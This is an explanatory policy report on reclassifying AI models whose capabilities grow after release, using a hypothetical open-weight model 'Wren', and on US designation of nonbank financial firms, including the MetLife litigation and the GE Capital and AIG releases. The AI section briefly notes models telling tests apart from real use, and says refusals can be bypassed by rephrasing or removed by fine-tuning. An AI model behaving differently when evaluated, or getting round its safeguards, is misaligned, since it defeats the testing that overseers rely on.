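# Regulating AI systems whose capabilities change after release: designation and redesignation

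## What designation means and how AI models change after release

Designation is an authority's formal decision to place a named firm, model or product in a class with stricter duties. After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, US financial regulators gained the power to designate companies outside banking, so that they could supervise those whose collapse might damage the whole financial system. Governments have since begun to do something similar with artificial intelligence. The EU AI Act has a stricter class for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a US executive order of June 2026 created a class of "covered frontier models". AI poses a particular difficulty because a model can become more capable after an authority has classified it.

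Regulators may therefore need to revisit a classification. Redesignation moves something already classified into a different class, as when a regulator shifts a bank into a tier with higher capital requirements. De-designation removes the designation and the duties that came with it.

### Designation, general rules, licences and thresholds

The standard American example of designation is section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010. It allows the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of financial regulators, to vote to place a financial company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes the chairperson. A company designated this way is called a systemically important financial institution, or SIFI. Each vote applies to a single company, so a rival in the same line of business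 takes on no new obligations unless the council votes on it too.

A general rule, by contrast, applies to an activity and binds anyone who carries it out. FSOC can also focus on activities. As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains, section 120 of the same act lets the council recommend that the primary regulators apply standards to a risky activity or practice across firms. FSOC's proposed guidance of March 2026, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), would organise the council's work around activities.

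Designation by itself forbids nothing, so a designated insurer can go on selling insurance, whereas a licence is permission that someone must have before acting. The US order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), explicitly separates the two. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities, but under section 3(c) nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. The order imposes no duties on developers, so the practical effect of designation depends on their consent. Those who volunteer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

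An automatic threshold covers every firm that crosses a set number, so no one has to make a decision about a particular firm. Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act uses both automatic thresholds and designation. Bank holding companies with $250 billion or more in assets fall under tougher standards automatically, while other financial companies do so only once FSOC has designated them. Some regimes combine the two methods. For example, regulators identify global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) each year by a numerical score, with some room for judgement.

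*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls thresholds a standard way to decide whom a regulation covers. The measure usually proposed for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes such a threshold as a way to pre-select potentially dangerous models for closer attention, using compute as a proxy for capability. The threshold is simple but, as the paper concedes, imprecise. Developers also know exactly where the line is, which encourages bunching, the clustering of firms or products just below a threshold.

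### The parts of an AI model and its surroundings

A model such as GPT-5 is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections inside the network. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models like GPT-5 from the systems people use, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

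Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. A hospital might train a general model on thousands of X-ray reports so that it reads X-rays better. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and can be cheap. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have produced highly capable models by fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model's output.

Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A coding assistant needs scaffolding to write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Tools are what the scaffold lets the model operate, such as a calculator, a browser or a company's database. Computation per answer is how much processing a model may use on one question. With the same weights, a model will often do better on a mathematics problem with two minutes to work than with two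 seconds. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1, which performs better on many tasks when it has more time to reason, as grounds for doubting that training compute will remain a good guide to capability.

All of these are post-training enhancements, a term that *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) uses for techniques that improve a model after its initial development. The developer or someone else can make these enhancements, either before release or long after it.

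Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best possible performance in a test. A tester who asks one question and records a failure has elicited very little. A more thorough tester might reword the question twenty times, supply tools and allow more computation. Because results depend on such choices, Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what something can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it includes an account of the elicitation. A capability profile therefore records what a model can do across several areas of risk, under stated conditions of use.

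An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Once people have copied it, nobody can recall it. The developer of a closed model can alter or withdraw it quickly because the model runs on machines the developer controls.

### One model, four months

The developer of Wren, a hypothetical open-weight model, trains it with 5 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights in March. In April a security company downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model on 5,000 worked solutions to hacking exercises, using about 10^19 operations, or two millionths of the original training compute. In May an independent programmer publishes a scaffold that breaks a goal into steps, runs the commands Wren writes, returns the error messages and logs failed attempts. In June a customer turns on internet access, so the combined system can read about software flaws that became public after Wren's training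 ended.

| Month | Change | Who makes it | Weights | Added training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Release | Developer | Original file | None |
| April | Fine-tune on hacking exercises | Security company | Changed, in a second file | About 0.0002% |
| May | New scaffold | Independent programmer | Unchanged | None |
| June | Internet access | Customer | Unchanged | None |

Only the April step changes the weights, and it creates a second model while leaving existing copies of the original Wren unchanged. The scaffold and the internet connection work with either model. A regulator who counted training operations would record very few in April and none afterwards, even though the June system may be able to do much that the March model could not do on its own.

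Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, sort 48 techniques along these lines. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while prompting, looking up documents and searching through several candidate answers do not. Their taxonomy also shows that weights can change with almost no computation, because some methods edit or merge them directly, and that a change can last without altering the weights, as when a firm maintains a library of documents for its model to consult.

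Developers also make both kinds of change to their own products. Bengio and colleagues describe continual fine-tuning and new connections to databases as routine maintenance after deployment, so a product can keep its name while the model behind it changes.

### Gained, discovered and unguarded capabilities

Suppose that in March Wren does not break into a practice server when a tester asks it to, but in June it does. This change could have happened in any of three ways, which would all look the same from outside.

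Wren may have gained the capability because someone changed its weights or surroundings. Someone may instead have discovered a capability that Wren already had in March but the tester failed to bring out. Or Wren may have been unguarded, meaning that a safeguard, such as its training to refuse or a filter on its answers, stopped working. In that case Wren could always do the task, and everyone may even have known it could.

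A model can gain a capability without a change to its weights, and a change to its weights can reveal a capability it already had. Li and Liu (2026) explain why in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts and computation. Further training is elicitation if it only makes behaviours inside this set more frequent, and creation if it enlarges the set.

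The mathematics is short. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to some question, R(y) the reward that training assigns to that answer, and β the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. The best distribution that training can reach is then

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(R(y)/β).

Training of this kind multiplies probabilities that already exist. If the original Wren breaks into the server once in 1,000 attempts, success becomes more likely than failure once the reward for success exceeds the reward for failure by more than β times the natural logarithm of 999, or about 6.9β. The score rises sharply, even though the model can do nothing that was impossible before. If p(y) is zero, no reward will raise it. Strictly speaking, a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so Li and Liu define the set by what is practically reachable.

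This suggests a test. At one success in 1,000, a tester who tries once will almost certainly see a failure, while one who tries 5,000 times, with an automatic way to recognise success, has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one success. So if the April fine-tune performs well, a tester can go back to the March file and sample it many more times. If it succeeds, the fine-tune made an existing capability reliable. If it keeps failing, that suggests the fine-tune added a capability, perhaps because the 5,000 worked solutions contained methods that Wren would never have produced. The June change left the weights as they were, so the system gained capability but the model did not. Li and Liu count tools and interaction with an environment among the things that can extend what is reachable, since they can bring in information that the model lacks.

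Li and Liu's argument is conceptual, and they say that accessible support depends on the budget and has no unique estimator. Regulators also should not assume that elicitation is harmless. A model that breaks into a server on every attempt is much more dangerous than one that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, whatever the improvement is called.

It is hard to say whether the May scaffold gave Wren a capability or revealed one, because the answer depends on how much effort the March tester ought to have made. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes judging that effort against the enhancement a motivated bad actor would carry out. By that standard, if a competent attacker would have built such a scaffold in March, the release test was inadequate and the capability counts as discovered. The paper also states that some further improvement is always possible and that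 how much elicitation is enough remains an open question. The boundary between gained and discovered capabilities is therefore partly a convention, set by whoever writes the testing rules. A poor test result may also reflect the model's behaviour under test as much as the tester's lack of effort, since Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

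Safeguards can fail with or without a change to the model's weights. Users can sometimes get past a refusal by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, which leaves the weights unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes as easy. Fine-tuning of this kind changes the weights but not the underlying capability.

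The three histories call for different responses. A gain produces something new to classify, and possibly a new party responsible for it. A discovery means that the original classification was based on a mistake, and that similar models which passed the same test should be reassessed. When a safeguard fails, a classification based on capability may have been right, and the urgent task is to repair the safeguard, if anyone still can. A retest trigger is an event, date or measured change that obliges someone to evaluate a released model again. Any rule that sets one has to allow for all three histories, because people may not yet know which has occurred when the trigger is met.

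### Where the comparison with finance holds and where it breaks

Banking supervisors have long tried to solve a related problem. The Basel Committee (2019), which sets international standards for bank supervision, measures a bank's global systemic importance by the damage its failure would do, regardless of how likely that failure is, so even a very well-run bank can rank near the top. US law is somewhat broader for companies outside banking. The U.S. Code also mentions risks that arise "because of their activities", but it still focuses mainly on distress and failure.

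An authority classifies an AI model based on what it can do or what people can use it to do, even if the model hasn't failed in any way. For example, a criminal could use Wren to break into a hospital's network without Wren malfunctioning.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) applies the financial idea more directly by proposing a class of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" for laboratories whose failure or compromise would have consequences across the AI sector. This suits a regulator concerned with the laboratory, but is less useful for the April version of Wren, which a different company made and now controls.

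Mehta acknowledges that the analogy with banking has limits. AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters rather than the years of a credit cycle, so supervisors have less time to make judgements. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet because it must add up, but no such accounting identity exists for AI capability. Nobody continuously reprices a laboratory's risk as trading partners do for a bank. A central bank can lend when a bank fails, but there is no equivalent remedy once a dangerous AI system has spread.

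The remaining difference is control, and it probably complicates reclassification the most. Outside events can weaken a bank, but outsiders cannot copy it, modify it and run the result under another name, as they can with an open-weight model. A designated financial company can also sell businesses and shrink until the case for designation weakens. The developer of an open-weight model cannot reduce its capabilities in the same way, because copies already in circulation keep them.

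## How US regulators designate a financial firm outside banking

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act applies to nonbank financial companies. These are, roughly, companies other than bank holding companies that get at least 85% of their revenue from financial business or hold at least 85% of their assets in it. An insurer, a consumer lender or a fund manager can meet that definition, but a car maker with a small finance arm does not. FSOC may also designate foreign companies, based mainly on their business in the United States.

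### The statutory test

The U.S. Code gives the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) two alternative grounds for designating a company. The distress ground covers a company whose "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability. The activities ground covers a company that could pose such a threat through the size, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of its activities, even if its finances are sound. FSOC relied on the distress ground for all four companies it has designated, so nobody has experience using the activities ground, which is the closer parallel to AI.

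FSOC must weigh eleven considerations when deciding whether to designate a company. Several concern the balance sheet: the company's leverage (how much it has borrowed relative to its own capital), its off-balance-sheet exposures, the nature of its assets, and its liabilities, especially short-term ones. Others concern its place in the economy, such as its dealings with other large financial firms and its importance as a lender to households, businesses, local governments and poorer communities. The council also considers whether the company owns assets or manages them for others, its mix of activities, and how much other agencies already regulate it. The last item lets the council consider any other risk-related factor. Congress set no weights or cut-offs. The list also does not mention the likelihood of distress or the cost of designation, and most of the later argument has been about those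 two omissions.

Designation requires a two-thirds majority, which is seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled, and members cannot delegate the decision. The majority must include the chairperson, who is the Treasury secretary, so no designation can go ahead against the wishes of the administration in office.

FSOC must also consult the company's main regulator and give the company written notice and a chance to be heard. In an emergency, the same two-thirds majority can waive or shorten the notice and hearing if it finds this necessary or appropriate to prevent or mitigate a threat to financial stability. FSOC must tell the company within 24 hours, and the company has ten days to ask for a hearing to contest the waiver. FSOC has never used this emergency power.

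An anti-evasion clause covers companies that organise themselves to escape the definition. Suppose a large lender merges with a hotel chain, so that finance falls to 80% of both its revenue and its assets. FSOC may still put the lending business under the Federal Reserve if it finds that the company has organised itself to evade the law. The council must also find that the financial activities "would" pose a threat, a higher standard than for an ordinary designation, which requires only that the company "could" pose one. It must report its reasons to Congress, and the Federal Reserve gains no authority over the hotels.

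### What Federal Reserve supervision demands

A designated company must register with the Federal Reserve within 180 days. Under section 165, the Fed must then set stricter standards for it than for ordinary firms. These cover capital, liquidity and risk management, and include regular stress tests and a plan for winding the company up quickly if it fails. The U.S. Code also lets FSOC recommend further measures, including contingent capital, which is debt that turns into equity when a firm is in trouble, and limits on short-term debt. The Fed can enforce these requirements as if the company were a bank holding company. If the company also has a business outside finance, the Fed may require it to move its financial activities into a separate intermediate holding company.

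Congress required FSOC, when recommending standards, to try to ensure that small changes in a company's characteristics do not produce "sharp, discontinuous changes" in the company's requirements. This can make requirements vary more gradually among designated companies, but it does little for a company on the boundary of designation, which is either under Fed supervision or outside it.

The standards also arrived late. The Fed issued its tailored standards for GE Capital in July 2015, two years after FSOC designated it. For the insurers AIG and Prudential, the Fed proposed standards in 2016 but had not completed them when FSOC released the companies. Anyone estimating the cost of designating an insurer in 2013 therefore had to do so before the rules existed.

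### The numerical screen of 2012

In April 2012 FSOC issued guidance that divided its review into three stages. In Stage 1, it compared companies against numerical thresholds, using mostly public data. A US company moved on to Stage 2 if it had at least $50 billion in total consolidated assets and met at least one of five other thresholds. Section 165 then applied to banks at the same $50 billion level.

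Harrow Finance, an invented company, lends to small businesses and leases them equipment. It funds its $80 billion of assets with $62 billion of debt, $10 billion of other liabilities and $8 billion of shareholders' money. It must repay $6 billion of the debt within a year.

| Measure | Threshold | Harrow | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total consolidated assets (required) | $50 billion | $80 billion | Yes |
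| Credit default swaps written on the company | $30 billion | $4 billion | No |
| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion | $1.2 billion | No |
| Total debt outstanding | $20 billion | $62 billion | Yes |
| Leverage (assets divided by equity) | 15 to 1 | 10 to 1 | No |
| Short-term debt as a share of assets | 10% | 7.5% | No |

A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a named borrower defaults, so a large volume of swaps on Harrow would show that many investors had money at stake in whether it survived. Few such swaps exist, and Harrow moves to Stage 2 because of its debt alone.

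The screen could miss a dangerous company. A rival with $49 billion in assets, leverage of 30 to 1 and a heavy reliance on overnight loans would be screened out at the first line of the table, although its collapse might be far more disorderly than Harrow's. FSOC therefore reserved the right to review companies that fell below the thresholds. Flagging a safe company did less harm, because meeting the screen led only to a closer look and imposed no new duties. Supporters of training-compute thresholds propose using them in much the same way, as an initial screen for AI.

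### The judgement that followed

In Stage 2, FSOC studied the company using public information and what other regulators already held. In Stage 3, it asked the company for data. The U.S. Code allows the council to require reports through the Office of Financial Research, a data and research unit within the Treasury. If FSOC still cannot tell whether a US company poses a threat, it may ask the Fed to examine the company solely to settle that question.

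The 2012 guidance grouped the statutory considerations into six categories. FSOC used size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could take over the company's work) to assess how much damage a company's distress would do. It used leverage, reliance on short-term funding and existing regulation to assess how vulnerable the company was to distress. FSOC then identified three routes by which trouble at the company might spread to others.

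The exposure route would run through Harrow's lenders. If money market funds hold most of the $6 billion of short-term debt, a default could cause losses at funds that savers regard as nearly as safe as cash. The asset liquidation route begins when those lenders refuse to renew their loans. Harrow must then find $6 billion within a year, perhaps by selling leases and business loans quickly. A rushed sale would lower the price of similar assets held by other firms. The last route is the loss of a critical service. If Harrow finances a large share of the country's medical clinics and no bank wants to take over that lending, the clinics may have to close or delay buying equipment.

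A sceptic on the council would answer that the remaining $56 billion of Harrow's debt is long-term, so most of its creditors cannot quickly withdraw their money. Banks may also be willing to take on its best customers. The guidance gave no formula for settling such a disagreement and no fixed weights for the six categories. Members had to vote on whether the damage would amount to a "threat to the financial stability of the United States".

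### The four companies

FSOC designated four companies in its first few years: AIG and GE Capital on July 8, 2013, Prudential Financial on September 19, 2013, and MetLife on December 18, 2014.

AIG was an insurer that the US government had rescued in 2008. In its published explanation for designating AIG, FSOC cited the company's size, its many ties to other financial firms, and its life insurance and annuity policies that customers could cash in early. If enough customers did so at once, AIG might have to sell large quantities of bonds into a falling market.

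GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, looked more like Harrow. FSOC noted that it was among the largest US issuers of commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, and that money market funds bought much of this debt. If investors stopped buying, GE Capital might have to sell assets quickly and cut its lending to the many consumers and mid-sized businesses that depended on it.

The reasons for designating Prudential and MetLife were similar to those for AIG, but gave more attention to derivatives, securities lending and other dealings in financial markets. They were also more contentious. Two members voted against designating Prudential, including Roy Woodall, the council's independent insurance expert. He objected that FSOC had assumed a mass withdrawal by policyholders that did not fit how life insurance works. Customers who surrender a policy early often pay a charge and lose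 cover they may be unable to replace, so they have less reason than bank depositors to rush to withdraw their money. Woodall was also the only member to vote against designating MetLife.

No company remains under designation. A court struck down MetLife's in 2016, and FSOC itself removed the other three by 2018.

### The guidance of 2012, 2019 and 2023, and the proposal of 2026

While the statute stayed the same, FSOC replaced its 2012 guidance in December 2019, replaced the new version in November 2023, and on March 25, 2026 proposed to return to most of the 2019 text.

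| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Individual companies, by numerical screen | Activities first | No fixed priority | Activities first |
| Harm that counts as a threat | Significant damage to the economy | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | Severe damage to the economy |
| Likelihood of distress | Vulnerability considered, no separate estimate | Assessed | Not assessed | Assessed |
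| Cost-benefit analysis | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Off-ramp before designation | No formal step | Early talks with the company | Early talks with the company | FSOC identifies steps that would reduce the threat |

The largest difference is the activities-based approach. Under the 2019 guidance, FSOC would first look for risky products or practices across the whole market, then work with the agencies that regulated them. It would consider designating a company only if that failed, for example because the company's risky business lay outside every regulator's jurisdiction. It expected such cases to be rare. FSOC argued that the existing agencies knew the firms and products better than it did, and that burdening one company but not its competitors would distort the market. In 2020 it applied this approach to the secondary mortgage market, reviewed the housing regulator's proposed capital rules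 for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and designated neither company.

The 2023 guidance removed the requirement that FSOC deal with activities first, though it could still choose to, on the reasoning that it should be able to respond to a threat wherever it came from. FSOC's proposal of March 2026 would restore that requirement. It would also let FSOC notify an agency of a risk in writing and ask it to reply by a set date with the action it planned to take. FSOC could still designate a company where a risk "cannot be, or is not" adequately addressed, so an agency's refusal to act could make designation possible again.

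Under the 2023 guidance, FSOC would assume that a company was already in serious distress and assess the consequences, much as the Basel Committee does with banks. Under the 2019 guidance and the 2026 proposal, FSOC would also estimate how likely that distress was and use the estimate in its cost-benefit analysis.

The reasoning fits in one line. Let *p* be the yearly probability of failure without designation, *q* the probability with it, *L* the damage a failure would do and *C* the yearly cost of designation. Leaving aside any effect of supervision on the damage itself, designation is worthwhile if

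(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*.

Suppose Harrow's failure would cause $300 billion of damage, supervision would halve the chance of failure, and designation would cost $450 million a year. If Harrow's yearly chance of failure is 0.4%, the expected benefit of supervision is $600 million a year, so FSOC should designate the firm. If the chance is 0.2%, the benefit is $300 million, so it should not. One failure in 250 years would justify designation and one in 500 would not, but no financial record is long enough to show which rate is correct. FSOC could therefore probably find a defensible estimate to support whichever decision it preferred.

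The off-ramp gives a company a chance to avoid designation by reducing the risk. After a preliminary review, FSOC would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take. Harrow, for example, might replace its short-term debt with five-year bonds. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who presented the proposal, told the council that this would let a company use its own expertise before the government stepped in, according to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026). The off-ramp could also give the council most of what it wanted without a lawsuit, but it would take more time, during which the company would remain undesignated.

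Beyond its procedural changes, the proposal would have FSOC begin treating impediments to economic growth, including burdensome regulation, as a possible source of financial instability. FSOC would also add asset valuations to its list of vulnerabilities and drop "destabilizing activities", which it now considers a poorly defined and circular category. The law firm Debevoise says in a note, *Back to the Future* (2026), that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation".

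The public record shows no final version of the proposal up to early December 2026, so the 2023 guidance apparently still applies. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on March 30, 2026, with comments due by May 14. Treasury staff presented the comments at FSOC's meeting on July 15, and the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) states that the council would "continue to work toward finalizing the guidance". *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of the next meeting on September 29, lists votes on the budget and the previous minutes but none on the guidance.

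### A high bar or an unused power

Supporters of the proposal think the early designations were mistakes and want to make them hard to repeat. At the March meeting Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, agreed that the bar for designation should be very high. Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said it is extremely difficult to predict the systemic effects of distress at such varied companies, and he doubted that rules written for large banks would suit them. He also argued that designation inevitably picks winners and losers. ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), a statement from the trade association for investment funds, welcomed the proposal as a step towards a more transparent and tailored framework.

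Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, called the government's treatment of MetLife one of the worst abuses of power he had seen in his career. Gould had worked on MetLife's side during its designation, so he knew the case well but was not neutral. He also argued that a cost-benefit analysis would force FSOC to ask whether bank-style regulation would reduce the particular risk it had found. That is a good question however hard it should be to designate a firm, because the Fed had not finished its standards for insurers when FSOC designated three of them.

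Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, went further, saying that designating companies outside banking had never been the right tool and that only Congress could correct the underlying flaws. A council with several members who hold that opinion is unlikely to designate any company, even if its guidance allows it to.

Critics of a high bar for designation worry most about timing. A company can look healthy until shortly before it fails, as AIG did, and by the time its distress seems likely, designation may frighten its creditors into pulling out their money. Janet Yellen, who chaired FSOC as Treasury secretary in 2023, said that completing a designation under the 2019 guidance, which lasted less than four years, could take six years.

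There is good evidence that the power has fallen out of use. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general who oversee the financial agencies, covered December 2019 to July 2024. FSOC's charter required its designations committee to meet every quarter, but the committee did not meet at all in that period. FSOC explained that nobody had identified or selected a company for designation. The inspectors called this a matter of concern but found no fault with how FSOC carried out its duties, because other committees were watching for risks. They suggested changing the charter so that the designations committee has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review.

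The high bar set in 2019 cannot fully explain the lack of designations. FSOC made its last designation in December 2014, then made none for five years under the looser 2012 guidance. The council lowered the bar again in 2023 but selected no company in the remaining eight months of the audit period. Guidance affects how the council would conduct a review, but designation also depends on its willingness to start one. The MetLife judgment and changes of Treasury secretary, whose vote is indispensable, probably reduced that willingness.

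Unpredictability is the stronger complaint, and people on both sides make it. Gould himself complained that successive councils had taken a step forward only to take a step back. Lise Kruse, a North Dakota state regulator and non-voting member of the council, asked for a durable and broadly accepted process. Unanimous votes have not produced one. JD Supra reported that the members approved the 2023 guidance unanimously, and according to ICI the vote to publish its proposed replacement was also unanimous, so a company planning five years ahead cannot treat either text as settled.

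ICI wants the Senate to pass the FSOC Improvement Act, which would require the council to consider alternatives before it designates a company. Putting this requirement in statute would make it harder for the next council to reverse. If the requirement turned out to make designation too difficult, Congress would have to pass another law to correct it.

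## How financial firms contest a designation and get it lifted

A company can oppose a designation before FSOC makes it, sue shortly afterwards (as MetLife did), or ask for release at a later review (as GE Capital, AIG and Prudential did).

### The rights and their deadlines

Section 113 of the *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025 text) contains most of these rights. The early warning in the first row comes from FSOC's own rules.

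| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| FSOC tells the company it is considering a designation | The company gets at least 30 days to submit material |
| FSOC sends a proposed designation, with its reasons | None |
| The company asks for a hearing | 30 days after receiving the proposal |
| FSOC holds the hearing | 30 days after receiving the request |
| FSOC sends its final decision, with its reasons | 60 days after the hearing |
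| The company sues | 30 days after receiving the final decision |
| FSOC re-evaluates the designation | At least once a year |

FSOC, the council that proposed the designation, also conducts the hearing. The hearing is in writing unless FSOC chooses to hear the company in person. If the company does not request a hearing, FSOC must send its final decision within 10 days of the deadline for requesting one.

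A company can sue to challenge its designation in Washington or in the federal district where it has its home office. The judge may consider only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". The court checks that FSOC considered the relevant factors and explained its decision rationally, but does not substitute its own judgement. The judge can then only dismiss the case or order FSOC to rescind the designation.

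FSOC re-evaluates each designation yearly and must lift it if it finds, by the same majority that designation requires, that the company no longer meets the statutory test. With ten members voting, four can keep a company under supervision even if the other six vote to release it, and the Treasury secretary can do so alone. Under the current guidance, a company can also ask for an earlier re-evaluation "in an appropriate case".

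The statutory deadlines cover only the end of the process. In MetLife's case, they applied to the last three and a half of 17 months. FSOC told the insurer in July 2013 that it was under review, and over the following year MetLife's representatives met staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC proposed the designation on September 4, 2014, held a hearing on November 3 and made its decision on December 18.

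### Why a judge struck down MetLife's designation

MetLife sued the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) on January 13, 2015, according to *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, a web page by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supported the insurer. Federal judge Rosemary Collyer ruled on March 30, 2016, in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016). She rejected MetLife's argument that its large foreign business put it outside the definition of a nonbank financial company, but she found three faults in FSOC's decision, any one of which was enough to overturn it.

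One ground was that FSOC had departed from its own 2012 guidance, which reserved three categories for assessing a company's vulnerability. When FSOC designated MetLife, it used those categories only to assess how the company's distress would affect others, and never assessed how vulnerable MetLife was.

FSOC replied that it had considered the weaknesses that make a company vulnerable, because the same weaknesses spread its distress. It denied ever promising to estimate the likelihood of distress, and argued that requiring an estimate would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. Collyer pointed out that the guidance described highly leveraged companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable". She explained that an agency may change its policy but must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. FSOC's lawyers insisted that the council had not changed its position, so it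 was very hard for them to argue that it had explained the change.

Collyer also found that FSOC had assumed the "significant damage on the broader economy" that its guidance required it to show. FSOC added up other parties' exposure to MetLife. It noted, for example, that investors held $30.6 billion of securities backed by the insurer's funding agreements and "could sustain losses". It did not estimate how much they would lose, which institutions would be in trouble or how markets would be harmed as a result.

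FSOC had also refused to deduct $48.7 billion of collateral from its total. A lender who is owed $100 and holds $100 of bonds as collateral may lose nothing if the borrower defaults. FSOC answered that the lender would then sell the bonds, which could lower their price and hurt everyone else who owned similar bonds. The point is reasonable, but it means that collateral reduces one danger while increasing another, and FSOC counted both in full without measuring either. "A summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction," Collyer wrote. She added that this kind of analysis would fit the activities ground, which FSOC had not used.

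Finally, Collyer faulted FSOC for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not ignore cost when deciding whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary". Section 113's wording is similar but narrower, requiring FSOC to consider any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate.

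FSOC argued that Congress had required cost-benefit analysis elsewhere in the Dodd-Frank Act but not for designations, that a cost to MetLife was not a risk to the financial system, and that any large costs would come from standards the Federal Reserve had not yet written. Collyer replied that billions of dollars in costs might weaken MetLife and make its distress more likely, which would make cost a risk-related factor. She rejected the argument about unwritten standards because FSOC had called cost irrelevant when it made the designation, and a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time.

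The cost ruling is the most open to dispute, because it depends on reading "risk-related" broadly. It is also the hardest for FSOC to avoid, because if the statute requires the council to consider cost, new guidance cannot remove that duty. The council could fix the other two faults by rewriting its guidance, and in 2023 it dropped the assessment of likelihood.

Jacob Lew, then Treasury secretary, publicly attacked the ruling as contrary to the lessons of the financial crisis. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2016) correctly replied that Collyer had never decided whether MetLife was systemically important. She ruled only on how FSOC had reached its decision. The government appealed, but FSOC dropped the appeal in January 2018, under a new administration. Collyer's judgment therefore stood, and no appeals court decided whether FSOC must consider cost.

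### How GE Capital shrank its way out

GE Capital got its designation lifted by becoming much smaller and safer. In April 2015 its parent, General Electric, announced that it would sell most of GE Capital's assets and keep the parts closest to its industrial business: aircraft leasing, energy finance and finance for its industrial customers. On March 31, 2016, GE Capital asked FSOC to lift the designation, and the council voted unanimously to do so on June 28. The figures below come from FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016).

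| | End of 2012 | End of 2015, adjusted for early 2016 sales | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion | −52% |
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion | −86% |
| Commercial paper | $43 billion | $5 billion | −88% |
| Deposits | $47 billion | $9 billion | −80% |
| Highly liquid assets | $57 billion | $77 billion | +35% |

In 2012 GE Capital had $57 billion of cash and other liquid assets against $98 billion of short-term funding and another $44 billion of long-term debt due within a year. If lenders had refused to renew their loans, it would have had to sell other assets quickly. By early 2016 its liquid assets exceeded everything due within a year. Money market funds, whose losses had been FSOC's main worry in 2013, no longer held any of its commercial paper.

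General Electric also guaranteed or took over nearly all of GE Capital's debt. This protected lenders, though FSOC acknowledged that it would not if the parent got into trouble at the same time. The council thought GE Capital would still be complicated to wind up and that a rushed sale of its remaining loans and leases could lower prices. It released the company anyway, because the law requires only that a company no longer meet the test for designation.

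### AIG and Prudential

AIG's case was much closer. FSOC re-evaluated the insurer in 2014 and 2015 and found too little change to justify release, as Senators Warren and Whitehouse (2017) noted in a letter to the council. In November 2016, AIG told FSOC that it was not contesting its designation. In July 2017, when a new Treasury secretary was chairing the council, AIG asked for release, and FSOC agreed on September 29.

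AIG had changed in some respects. It had reduced its debt and its dealings in financial markets, and had sold an aircraft-leasing business and a mortgage insurer. Christopher Giancarlo, who chaired the derivatives regulator, calculated that AIG's net derivatives liabilities had fallen from $4 billion when FSOC designated it to $2 billion. But they had been $18 billion in 2007, so most of the fall came before the designation.

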